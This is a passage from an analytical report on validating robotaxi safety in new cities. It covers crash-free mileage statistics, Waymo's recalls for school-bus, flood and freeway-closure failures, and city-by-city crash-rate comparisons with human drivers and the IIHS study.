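These accounts of the rules mention no minimum mAP, NDS or PDMS, and no limit on how far these scores may drop between cities. A company whose offline scores fell sharply in a new city could still meet the requirements described here if it showed by other means that the complete system was safe enough there.

### The rule of three

Test driving is the most direct way to show this, but crashes are so rare that a short test without one proves little. Suppose a car crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The chance of driving N miles without a crash is

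P(no crashes) = e^(−rN)

This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So if a fleet has no crashes in N miles, the upper limit on its crash rate, with 95% confidence, is

upper limit ≈ 3 / N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table uses it to calculate how far a company would have to drive without a crash to show that its crash rate is below the human benchmark. The benchmarks are averages for the five areas in Waymo's safety data.

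| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |

If a company tests 50 cars in a new city for 90 days, and each car drives 100 miles a day, the fleet covers 450,000 miles. With no injury crashes, the upper limit on the injury crash rate is 6.7 per million miles, still well above the human benchmark. The same limit applies to serious-injury crashes, where it is about 32 times the benchmark.

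Wayve's 90-city test was smaller than this. Its 10,000 hours come to 250,000 miles at an assumed average of 25 mph. Even if there were no injury crashes, the upper limit on the injury-crash rate would be 12 per million miles for all the cities together. The average city had about 2,800 miles, which would put its limit above 1,000 per million miles.

The distance needed also depends on how dangerous the city is for human drivers. To show fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a company would need about 450,000 crash-free miles in San Francisco but 1.5 million in Phoenix, where human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile. Even after launch, a large fleet can take a long time to drive enough miles to make the same comparison for serious injuries. Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, but the upper limit on its serious-injury crash rate, 0.35 per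 million miles, is still above Atlanta's human benchmark of 0.22.

A very safe system could also fail the test by bad luck, partly because other drivers can hit it. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet has a 41% chance of at least one injury crash in 800,000 miles. With one crash, the upper limit on the crash rate becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of miles driven, so the company would need 1.3 million miles instead.

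Standards don't necessarily require such distances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* quotes a draft international standard on cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The draft suggests about as much road testing as is done for current driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises throughout. The amount of testing would then be based on existing practice, not directly on the crash rate a company wants to demonstrate.

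### Dangers that the test never meets

The rule of three also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles after launch. A test that runs from May to July can't measure the risk on icy roads, however many crash-free miles it includes. The same problem arises if the public service later adds freeways or more night driving.

Even when the conditions match, a short test can miss a rare danger. If a local hazard occurs once per million miles, the 450,000-mile test has a 64% chance (e^(−0.45)) of never encountering it. A service that drives a million miles a month would encounter it about once a month.

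Local testing is therefore most useful for errors that happen often. If the software misreads a type of lane marking found on every tenth street, the test cars will encounter it on the first day, and engineers can correct the error and test again. Frequent errors are also the most likely to lower an average benchmark score, so preparation could remove most of an offline accuracy drop while doing almost nothing about the rarest dangers.

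### Failures that the test driver prevents

The crash rate over supervised miles measures the car and the test driver together, because the driver takes over when the car seems about to make a serious mistake. A record of no crashes in 450,000 supervised miles therefore gives no upper limit on how often the car would crash without a test driver.

To correct for this, a company can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo's predicted collision rate combines real crashes with these simulated outcomes. The method also gets more information from a short test, since takeovers are much more common than crashes.

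Suppose the test driver takes over 45 times in 450,000 miles, and simulation indicates that 3 of those takeovers prevented a crash. The predicted rate is then 6.7 crashes per million miles. If the simulated pedestrians and drivers avoid collisions more often than real ones would, the true number might be 6, which would double the rate. The prediction therefore depends on how accurately the simulation models other people's behaviour, and that model may come from another city.

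Other failures never prompt a takeover. If the car doesn't detect a child who stays on the pavement, it drives past normally and the test driver has no reason to intervene. The same error would matter if the child stepped into the road. To find such errors, the company has to check recordings for people the system missed, which is offline evaluation again, this time with local data.

### Counting miles from other cities

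A company with a long record elsewhere doesn't start from zero in a new city. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's readiness review uses data from earlier deployments if it is still relevant to how the new version behaves. One simple way to express this is

effective miles = local miles + w × miles elsewhere

Here w is the weight given to the earlier record, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (as good as local driving). Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles in other cities and 450,000 in the new one, all without a serious-injury crash. To reach the 14 million miles in the table, it would need a w of about 0.14. With a w of 0.02, it would have 2.45 million effective miles, and the upper limit would be 1.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, nearly six times the human benchmark.

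The local miles hardly affect either result, so the argument for launching depends mainly on w, the weight given to the earlier miles. Offline tests could help a company choose w. The earlier miles deserve more weight if the company's detectors make the same kinds of errors equally often in the new city and at home, and less if accuracy is still much lower in the new city after local training.

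## Which dangers in a new city do the benchmarks leave out?

Good offline scores in a new city are a reason to trust miles driven elsewhere, but only for the errors that offline tests count. A model could detect every labelled object and match every recorded path and still drive past a school bus picking up children, onto a flooded road, or into a lane that a road crew has closed. Waymo's cars did all three between September 2025 and November 2026. These cases are the best evidence that cross-city drops understate danger. They belong to H, the term in the first section's sum for hazards that benchmarks leave out.

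The benchmarks leave out four kinds of danger: local rules and customs, rare events, changes to the road since it was recorded, and failures of operations or communication. Much of the detail below comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The causes given in these reports are Waymo's own explanations. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually changes the software or restricts where the cars drive.

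### Local rules: stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses* reports that the Atlanta case led Austin's school district to check its bus cameras, and that the district found about 20 violations. Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

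Waymo's cars had detected the school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a bad interaction between two parts of the software. One keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicts what road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to make room. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

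A perfect detection score would not have revealed this, because the nuScenes labels distinguish moving, stopped and parked buses but don't record whether a stop arm is out. PDMS can even score the violation higher than waiting if the bus is in the opposite lane and the rule-based planner that sets the standard for progress would drive on. In that case, a plan that keeps waiting makes no progress and scores (5 + 2 + 0) / 12, or 0.58, while a plan that passes the bus without coming close to anyone can score 1.

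Displacement error measures how far a model's path is from the recorded driver's, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. When a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, five human drivers passed it during the same stop, according to the NTSB. If one of them had been the recorded driver, a model that stopped as the law requires would have had a larger error than one that passed the bus.

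Benchmarks do register some violations of local rules. The Singapore planner that kept left in Boston had a head-on collision in simulation, which lowered its score. The side of the road a car must drive on affects every path, but breaking a rule about when to wait may not lower any score if the car hits nothing.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district reported another violation on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Two more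 followed in mid-January.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. If the total includes the 12 cited incidents, which all happened before the fix was complete, more than 12 others must have happened afterward.

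The fix didn't end the violations, though it may have made them rarer. Suppose 20 incidents happened in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update, and 30 in the next 36 weeks of term. Most incidents would then have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds, from 2.5 to 0.8. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

### Rare events: flooded roads

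On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Other Waymo cars had stalled in flooded streets in Austin, and SFist (2026) mentions similar incidents in other cities without giving a total.

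The car detected the water but made the wrong decision about how to respond. A benchmark would probably also have missed a failure to detect the water, because water is not one of the ten object classes in the nuScenes detection score. PDMS can give full marks to a plan that drives into deep water, because the map it uses to check whether a plan leaves the road shows a flooded lane as an ordinary lane.

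Displacement error could reveal the mistake of driving into a flood if the recorded driver turned back, but the recording would have to include a flood. If a car meets one dangerous flood per million miles, the four miles of nuScenes test driving in each city have a 1 in 250,000 chance of including one.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy. It is unclear how well the restrictions have worked. They reduce how often the cars encounter floods but don't correct the decision to drive on, so the cars would still be at risk on roads Waymo didn't expect to flood.

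### Changes to the road: closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed parts of freeways 13 times in spring 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognize ramp-closure signs, a perception failure, and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but the report does not say which happened in each Bay Area case.

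The nuScenes detection score covers traffic cones but not signs, and even if a detector finds every cone, the planner may not treat the row as a barrier. PDMS again relies on a map, which still shows the closed lane as open. A plan that passes between two cones without touching them can get a full score, even if there are workers a few hundred metres beyond them.

Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closure.

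The remedy did not end the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, so the rate per mile could have fallen. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

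California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused its freeway service in every market and filed a second recall. Rivers reports that this recall covers 4,488 vehicles, although The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, the figure from the earlier recall. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

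All 13 spring incidents happened on just three days, with five cars involved on April 19 and seven on May 18. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. The rule of three in the previous section assumes that crashes are independent, so it understates the risk from shared faults. A fleet could drive for months without an incident and then have seven in one day when a crew arranges its cones in an unfamiliar way.

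### Failures of operations and communication

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, using patrol cars to hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

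Two weeks later, Waymo filed a separate recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo had already installed the fix by then. It's too early to tell whether the fix works.

The nuScenes detection score counts a police officer as an ordinary pedestrian and leaves out police vehicles, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the system recognized an order to stop. In PDMS, a plan that overtakes slow patrol cars earns points for progress as long as it stays on the road and keeps its distance.

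Some failures involve people who don't appear in a benchmark. No offline score for the car's software could include the remote agent's wrong answer in the Austin incident of January 12 or the surge in requests for help during the San Francisco power outage.

### Did the new city cause the fault?

None of these faults seems to have come from a lack of local training data. For each fault, the table lists what the software recognized and, separately, how the location contributed. The last column is a judgment about which tests could have exposed the fault.

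| Case | Did the software recognize the hazard? | What the place contributed | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes, the cars slowed or stopped | School buses, and cameras that recorded the violations | A simulated or staged bus stop, repeated for every software release |
| San Antonio flood | Yes | Heavy rain and a fast road | A simulated flooded lane, in any city |
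| Phoenix ramp closures | No, the cars missed the signs | Planned roadworks | Recordings of closures, with the signs labelled |
| Bay Area lane closures | Unclear | Cones beside an open lane | A simulated closure with another hazard nearby |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | The car was unsure and asked | A bus stop on a busy road | A test of the remote staff |

The school-bus fault came from a software release that Waymo sent to its whole fleet. Waymo had opened its services in Austin and Atlanta earlier in 2025, before the faulty version existed, so even a perfect pre-launch test in either city would have missed the fault. An offline test of the new release might have shown an improvement if the release's predictions were more accurate on average.

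The flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, long before Waymo carried passengers in San Antonio, so the fault was probably general, and a flooded road in a new city exposed it. The freeway incidents that led to the first closure recall happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, Waymo's oldest markets.

This creates a second problem for cross-city drops, even if researchers add the missing hazards to their benchmarks. A drop is the difference in accuracy between two cities, so an error rate that is the same in both cancels out. Suppose a benchmark counts entries into closed lanes, and a system enters 2% of closures both at home and in the new city. The drop is zero, but if the new city has ten times as many closures per mile, the system will enter closed lanes ten times as often per mile there. In the formula from the section on perception errors, f (how often the situation arises)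 has risen tenfold while m (the chance of a relevant error) has stayed the same.

Recall reports may also understate how common local faults are. If the software misreads a single junction, a company can correct its map or route cars around it, and the public may never hear about it. Faults that lead to a recall are more likely to be general. These recalls therefore show that serious faults can be general, but not that local faults are rare.

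A local version of today's benchmarks would probably have missed every case in the table. More useful tests would be organized by hazard and repeated in all cities for each new software version. Local knowledge would still help decide what to include. San Antonio's road managers know which crossings flood, and Austin's school district knows where its buses stop, even if neither has recordings that could train a driving model.

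### Visible, corrected and rarely harmful?

Waymo describes its November recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety, and the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents". A defender of the company could add that the failures are easy to see, that one update corrects the whole fleet, and that hardly anyone has been hurt.

Much of this is true. Waymo found the first school-bus violation through its own monitoring on September 22, 2025, three days before the first citation. All 3,067 affected cars had the update eight weeks after that discovery, faster than anyone could retrain as many human drivers. The school-bus and closed-freeway incidents caused no reported collisions, and the car in the San Antonio flood was empty. These failures also don't cancel out Waymo's overall record of 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

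The claim about correction is the weakest part of the defence. Violations continued after both the school-bus update and the first freeway update, and the flood recall began without a permanent remedy. Fleet-wide updates can also spread a fault, as the August 2025 release did.

The failures are also easier to detect in some cities than in others. Austin's count depends partly on cameras on its buses, so it can't be compared directly with Atlanta's six cases or with a city where nobody checked. Waymo's monitoring can find violations that outsiders miss, but NHTSA's total is confidential, so outsiders can't check how complete the public record is.

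Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026 with no reported collisions or injuries. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. By the rule of three, up to about 12% of such entries could still lead to a collision, and the true limit is higher because the incidents came in clusters. A collision at freeway speed in a lane full of road workers could kill several people.

In the school-bus recall report, Waymo notes that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars passed the buses. Working sensors lower the risk if a child is visible, but a bus can hide a child until it is too late to brake. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA (2026).

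The defence is a reasonable answer to the claim that these failures have already made Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers. It is less convincing as a reason to launch in a new city, because it relies on finding faults after the cars have met the hazard in traffic. According to Potter, California now wants evidence that Waymo's cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before they return to the state's freeways.

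## What do crash records from new cities show, and could they reveal a link?

In all five cities where Waymo publishes crash rates, including Austin and Atlanta, the two newest markets in the data, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But these records can't yet show whether Waymo crashes more often in cities where its models lose more accuracy. Crashes are rare, the data cover only five cities, and Waymo's public safety files contain no offline scores to compare with the crash rates.

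### Waymo's record in five cities

The table shows Waymo's crashes per million miles through June 2026. An airbag crash is one in which an airbag opened in any vehicle involved. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates and mileages. Each 95% interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well if crashes happen independently (a Poisson model).

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Injury rate (95% interval) | Human injury benchmark | Airbag rate | Human airbag benchmark |
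|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 0.23 | 2.77 |
| All five | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 0.29 | 1.61 |

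Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rate varies much less between cities and is almost uncorrelated with the human rate (a rank correlation of 0.1). Waymo's percentage reduction relative to human drivers therefore depends heavily on how often people crash in each city. Its injury crash rate is 65% below the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco, although Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly close.

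Shahan (2025), in *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, remarked on how similar the results in an earlier release were across cities. The latest figures are also consistent with similar rates. If Waymo's true injury rate were the same everywhere, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Los Angeles is the most likely exception, with a rate about 50% higher than Phoenix's. That difference would be statistically significant by the usual test if it were the only comparison, but it is the clearest of ten possible comparisons between pairs of cities.

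Atlanta's record is short because the city entered the analysis only in June 2026, when Waymo (2026) published data through March. Even the top of the interval for Atlanta's rate, 1.67, is about a quarter of the human benchmark, but it is two and a half times Waymo's overall rate. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than Atlanta's drivers, but weak evidence about whether they do worse in Atlanta than in Waymo's other cities.

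### Early and later miles in Austin

If a new city is more dangerous for a robotaxi at first, the robotaxi's crash rate there should fall as the company gains local experience. Austin is the best place to check this because Waymo's public data cover the city almost from the start. Waymo had driven 0.6 million driverless miles there by the end of 2024, and EVMagz gives a total of 3.2 million for June 2025.

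By September 2025, Waymo had recorded 4 injury crashes in Austin. The total rose to 7 in its December release and 11 in its March 2026 release, and it was still 11 in June. Subtracting each total from the next gives the number of new crashes in each period.

| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to September 2025 | 6.3 | 4 | 0.63 | 1 |
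| October to December 2025 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.68 | 3 |
| January to March 2026 | 5.1 | 4 | 0.79 | 0 |
| April to June 2026 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Through December 2025, the injury rate was 0.65 per million miles, based on 7 crashes. Over the following six months and almost the same distance, it was 0.39, based on 4 crashes. Chance could easily explain this drop, so it is not good evidence of learning. The true rate in the later period could be anywhere from an eighth of the earlier rate to 2.3 times as high.

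The most recent count may also rise. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) describes a crash that it first reported without injuries and reclassified after injuries appeared in a revised report.

The first row is the most relevant to launches. Four crashes in 6.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6 per million miles, about half the human benchmark. So even in its early months in Austin, Waymo very probably had fewer injury crashes per mile than local drivers. The count is also compatible with a rate twice as high as in Waymo's other cities.

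### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles. The mileage data still came from Waymo, but the researchers chose the crashes and the human benchmark themselves.

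The team's main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even a scrape, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The team reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving the company's car. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

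The next table compares those 64 crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, again per million miles. The intervals follow from the counts.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
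| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.64) | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The study also helps explain the small reduction in Waymo's front-to-rear crashes noted earlier. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. This supports the idea that Waymo's driving has prevented most of the rear-end crashes it could cause, with much less effect on those that other drivers cause.

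### Two crashes in Austin

The Austin result rests on two crashes in 0.555 million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below that of human drivers. With one more, it would have been 55% above. (The paper's text gives the difference as 3% and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives it as 4%, apparently because of rounding. The unrounded figure is 3.6%.)

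The interval runs from 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be far below the human one or nearly four times as high. Even if Waymo's crash rate in Austin were 68% below that of human drivers there, matching the study's average for all four cities, its cars would still have two or more crashes over that distance about 13% of the time.

Neither crash injured anyone, so neither would count as an injury crash in Waymo's data, which now include 38 times as many Austin miles. The two sources don't contradict each other about Austin, because the Institute's study covered a very short period before the public service opened and counted a much milder type of crash.

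### Why the San Francisco results differ

San Francisco needs a different explanation because its record is larger, with 25 crashes in 16 million miles. Part of the difference comes from the type of crash counted. If the Institute's comparison includes only injury crashes, Waymo's rate is 75% lower than the human rate, compared with 35% lower for all crashes.

California's police records probably cause much of that gap. According to Waymo's release notes, these records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The Institute's figures fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in the San Francisco area but 41% in Austin, where the same $1,000 threshold applies. If the San Francisco share were also 41%, the human crash rate would be about 3.1 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 50% below that.

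The rest of the difference comes mainly from the human benchmark. The Institute counted only injury crashes in police records, while Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the Institute's rates by 0.68 applies the same correction, so the two can be compared directly.

| City | Institute's human injury rate | After correction | Waymo's human benchmark |
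|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The corrected benchmarks from Waymo and from Teoh and colleagues are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than 50% higher in Austin and 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. The two sources cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban region, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo didn't operate at the time. Waymo starts from county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are usually dense and have many crashes. In July 2024, this weighting alone raised Waymo's injury benchmark by 29% across its cities.

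Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a car in central San Francisco should be compared with people who drive there. But the result then depends on the company's own model of local risk. If we compare Waymo's current rate of 0.67 with the Institute's corrected benchmark instead, the reduction in San Francisco falls from 90% to 64%, which still favours Waymo.

The choice would greatly affect any search for a link with offline scores. San Francisco is the best of five cities by Waymo's percentage reductions in injury crashes, but the second-worst of four by the Institute's percentage reductions in all crashes. A researcher who used the percentage reduction as the outcome could therefore find or miss a link because of the human benchmark. It would be safer to analyse Waymo's own crash rate and include the human rate as a separate measure of how difficult the streets are.

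### The miles needed to detect a doubled crash rate

Suppose a large offline drop really did double Waymo's crash rate in a new city. A statistical test would detect this only after enough miles. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. If r is the normal crash rate, the company needs the smallest distance N for which some alarm threshold k satisfies both conditions:

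P(at least k crashes, if rN are expected) ≤ 5%

P(at least k crashes, if 2rN are expected) ≥ 80%

The smallest workable threshold is 15 crashes. With that threshold, the expected number of crashes is about 9.1 at the normal rate and about 18.2 at the doubled rate. Dividing 9.1 by Waymo's rates gives the distances.

| Outcome | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
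| Injury crash | 0.67 | 14 million |
| Airbag crash | 0.29 | 31 million |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.011 | about 820 million |

These distances are slightly too short, because the calculation assumes the normal rate is known exactly. Austin passed 14 million miles in early 2026, and its record now rules out a doubled injury rate on average. Atlanta hasn't reached that distance. Only Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles have enough miles for the airbag test.

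The effect of an offline accuracy drop should be largest in a city's first months, before the company has corrected its errors. That period is over by the time robotaxis have driven 14 million miles there. Over the first million miles, the test would reliably detect a higher injury rate only if it were more than six times the normal level.

### Crashes that other people cause

The calculation also assumes that worse perception would double all crashes, which is unrealistic. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. There is little reason to expect worse perception to double the crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind at a red light.

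If Waymo also contributes to 16% of its injury crashes, then doubling the number it contributes to would raise its total injury crash rate only from 0.67 to about 0.77. Detecting that change would take almost 400 million miles, more than Waymo has driven in all its cities combined. A fleet could therefore have a serious new weakness without a visible change in its crash rate.

Counting only the crashes to which the car contributed would reduce the distance to about 87 million miles, but somebody would have to judge each crash, usually from a description that the company wrote. This count could also miss some of the effect, because a car with weaker perception might fail to avoid crashes that other drivers start, and reviewers might blame those crashes on the other drivers.

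### Offline scores and the number of cities

Testing the link requires an offline score and a crash rate for the same system in the same city. Waymo's public files list its miles, crashes, human benchmarks and where it drove, but not its models' accuracy. Wayve has published both offline and road results, but without units.

Academic benchmarks can't show whether offline accuracy drops predict crashes either. None of NAVSIM's four cities is among the five in Waymo's crash data, though Las Vegas could become the first city in both now that Waymo operates there. Even then, the benchmark scores would come from a different model than the one driving Waymo's cars.

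With only five cities, a strong correlation can easily appear by chance. Two unrelated rankings of five cities have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 24 cities, even with a precise crash rate for each.

At 14 million miles, a city's injury rate has a random error of about a third. If the true rates vary between cities by about 20%, somewhat more than Waymo's five cities suggest, most of the observed variation would be noise. A true correlation of 0.5 between accuracy drops and injury rates would then appear as about 0.26, and detecting it would take about 90 cities and 1.3 billion miles in total.

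The five cities are also too alike in some respects for a study of them alone to show what happens after a change as large as the one from Boston to Singapore. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data gets much snow. Traffic in all five drives on the right, and the road signs are American.

### Launch decisions can hide a link

Even with many cities, a simple comparison could mislead because companies choose where and when to launch. Before launching, they prepare with local data and testing, and they can spend more time preparing in cities where the system does worst.

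A company's software might initially lose 5, 20 and 35 points of PDMS in three new cities. The company could spend two months preparing in the first city and eight in the second, then launch in both and have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in each. If the cars never met its standard in the third city, it wouldn't launch there. The crash records would then cover only the first two cities, which had very different drops but about the same crash rate. A researcher would conclude that the drop had no predictive value, even though the larger drops were in the city that needed more preparation and the city where the cars were never ready.

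Hospitals create the same problem when they give the sickest patients the most treatment. If those patients then do as well as everyone else, that doesn't show the first diagnosis was useless. The company could also keep the crash rate low in a difficult city by excluding the hardest streets and conditions from its operational design domain.

The selection could also work the other way. A company might start in cities similar to the ones it knows, and have small accuracy drops and low crash rates there. If it later entered unfamiliar cities using newer software, the drops would grow over time while crash rates fell.

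### Changing software

A city's crash rate covers many software releases, which Waymo groups together because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. In its four older markets, about 35% of all miles date from the first half of 2026. The share is 49% in Austin and 26% in Phoenix, so comparing their full records partly compares newer software with older software.

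Comparing the same six months reduces this problem by excluding old software, but it also excludes most of the evidence. From January to June 2026, the injury rates per million miles were 0.82 in Los Angeles, again the highest, 0.51 in Phoenix, 0.48 in San Francisco and 0.39 in Austin. Austin's rate comes from only four crashes, and its interval runs from 0.11 to 0.99.

### Companies that don't publish mileage

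Data from other robotaxi companies could cover more cities and more varied systems. These companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not their mileage. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

In the Institute's study, 41 of the crashes serious enough for a police report involved driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can say whether that was many or few. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its miles by month, location and whether a person was supervising. They also warn that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies or to the next cities Waymo enters.

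### Minor contacts, near misses and hard braking

Events that happen more often than crashes, such as hard braking, could give an earlier answer. If a car brakes hard once per 1,000 miles, a company would need only about 9,100 miles to detect a doubling of that rate, and could do so within days of starting tests in a new city. But these events are useful only if they predict crashes.

The Institute's data allow a partial check because the companies also reported very minor contacts. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported contacts and crashes in 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million. A doubling of that rate would be detectable after about 1.2 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance needed with injury crashes.

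But the number of contacts in a city would have been a poor guide to its number of serious crashes. Across all companies, including supervised driving, 33% of the incidents in Phoenix were serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 19% in San Francisco and Austin and 13% in Los Angeles. At those rates, Phoenix would have about 2.5 times as many serious crashes as Los Angeles for the same number of contacts. The share also differed between companies, at 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo.

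Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report every minor contact, but they must still report one with little damage if their own car struck another vehicle or object. Waymo points out that this means the total can't be compared with human records. Because the rule changed, researchers also can't simply compare contacts in cities that opened before June 2025 with those in cities that opened after.

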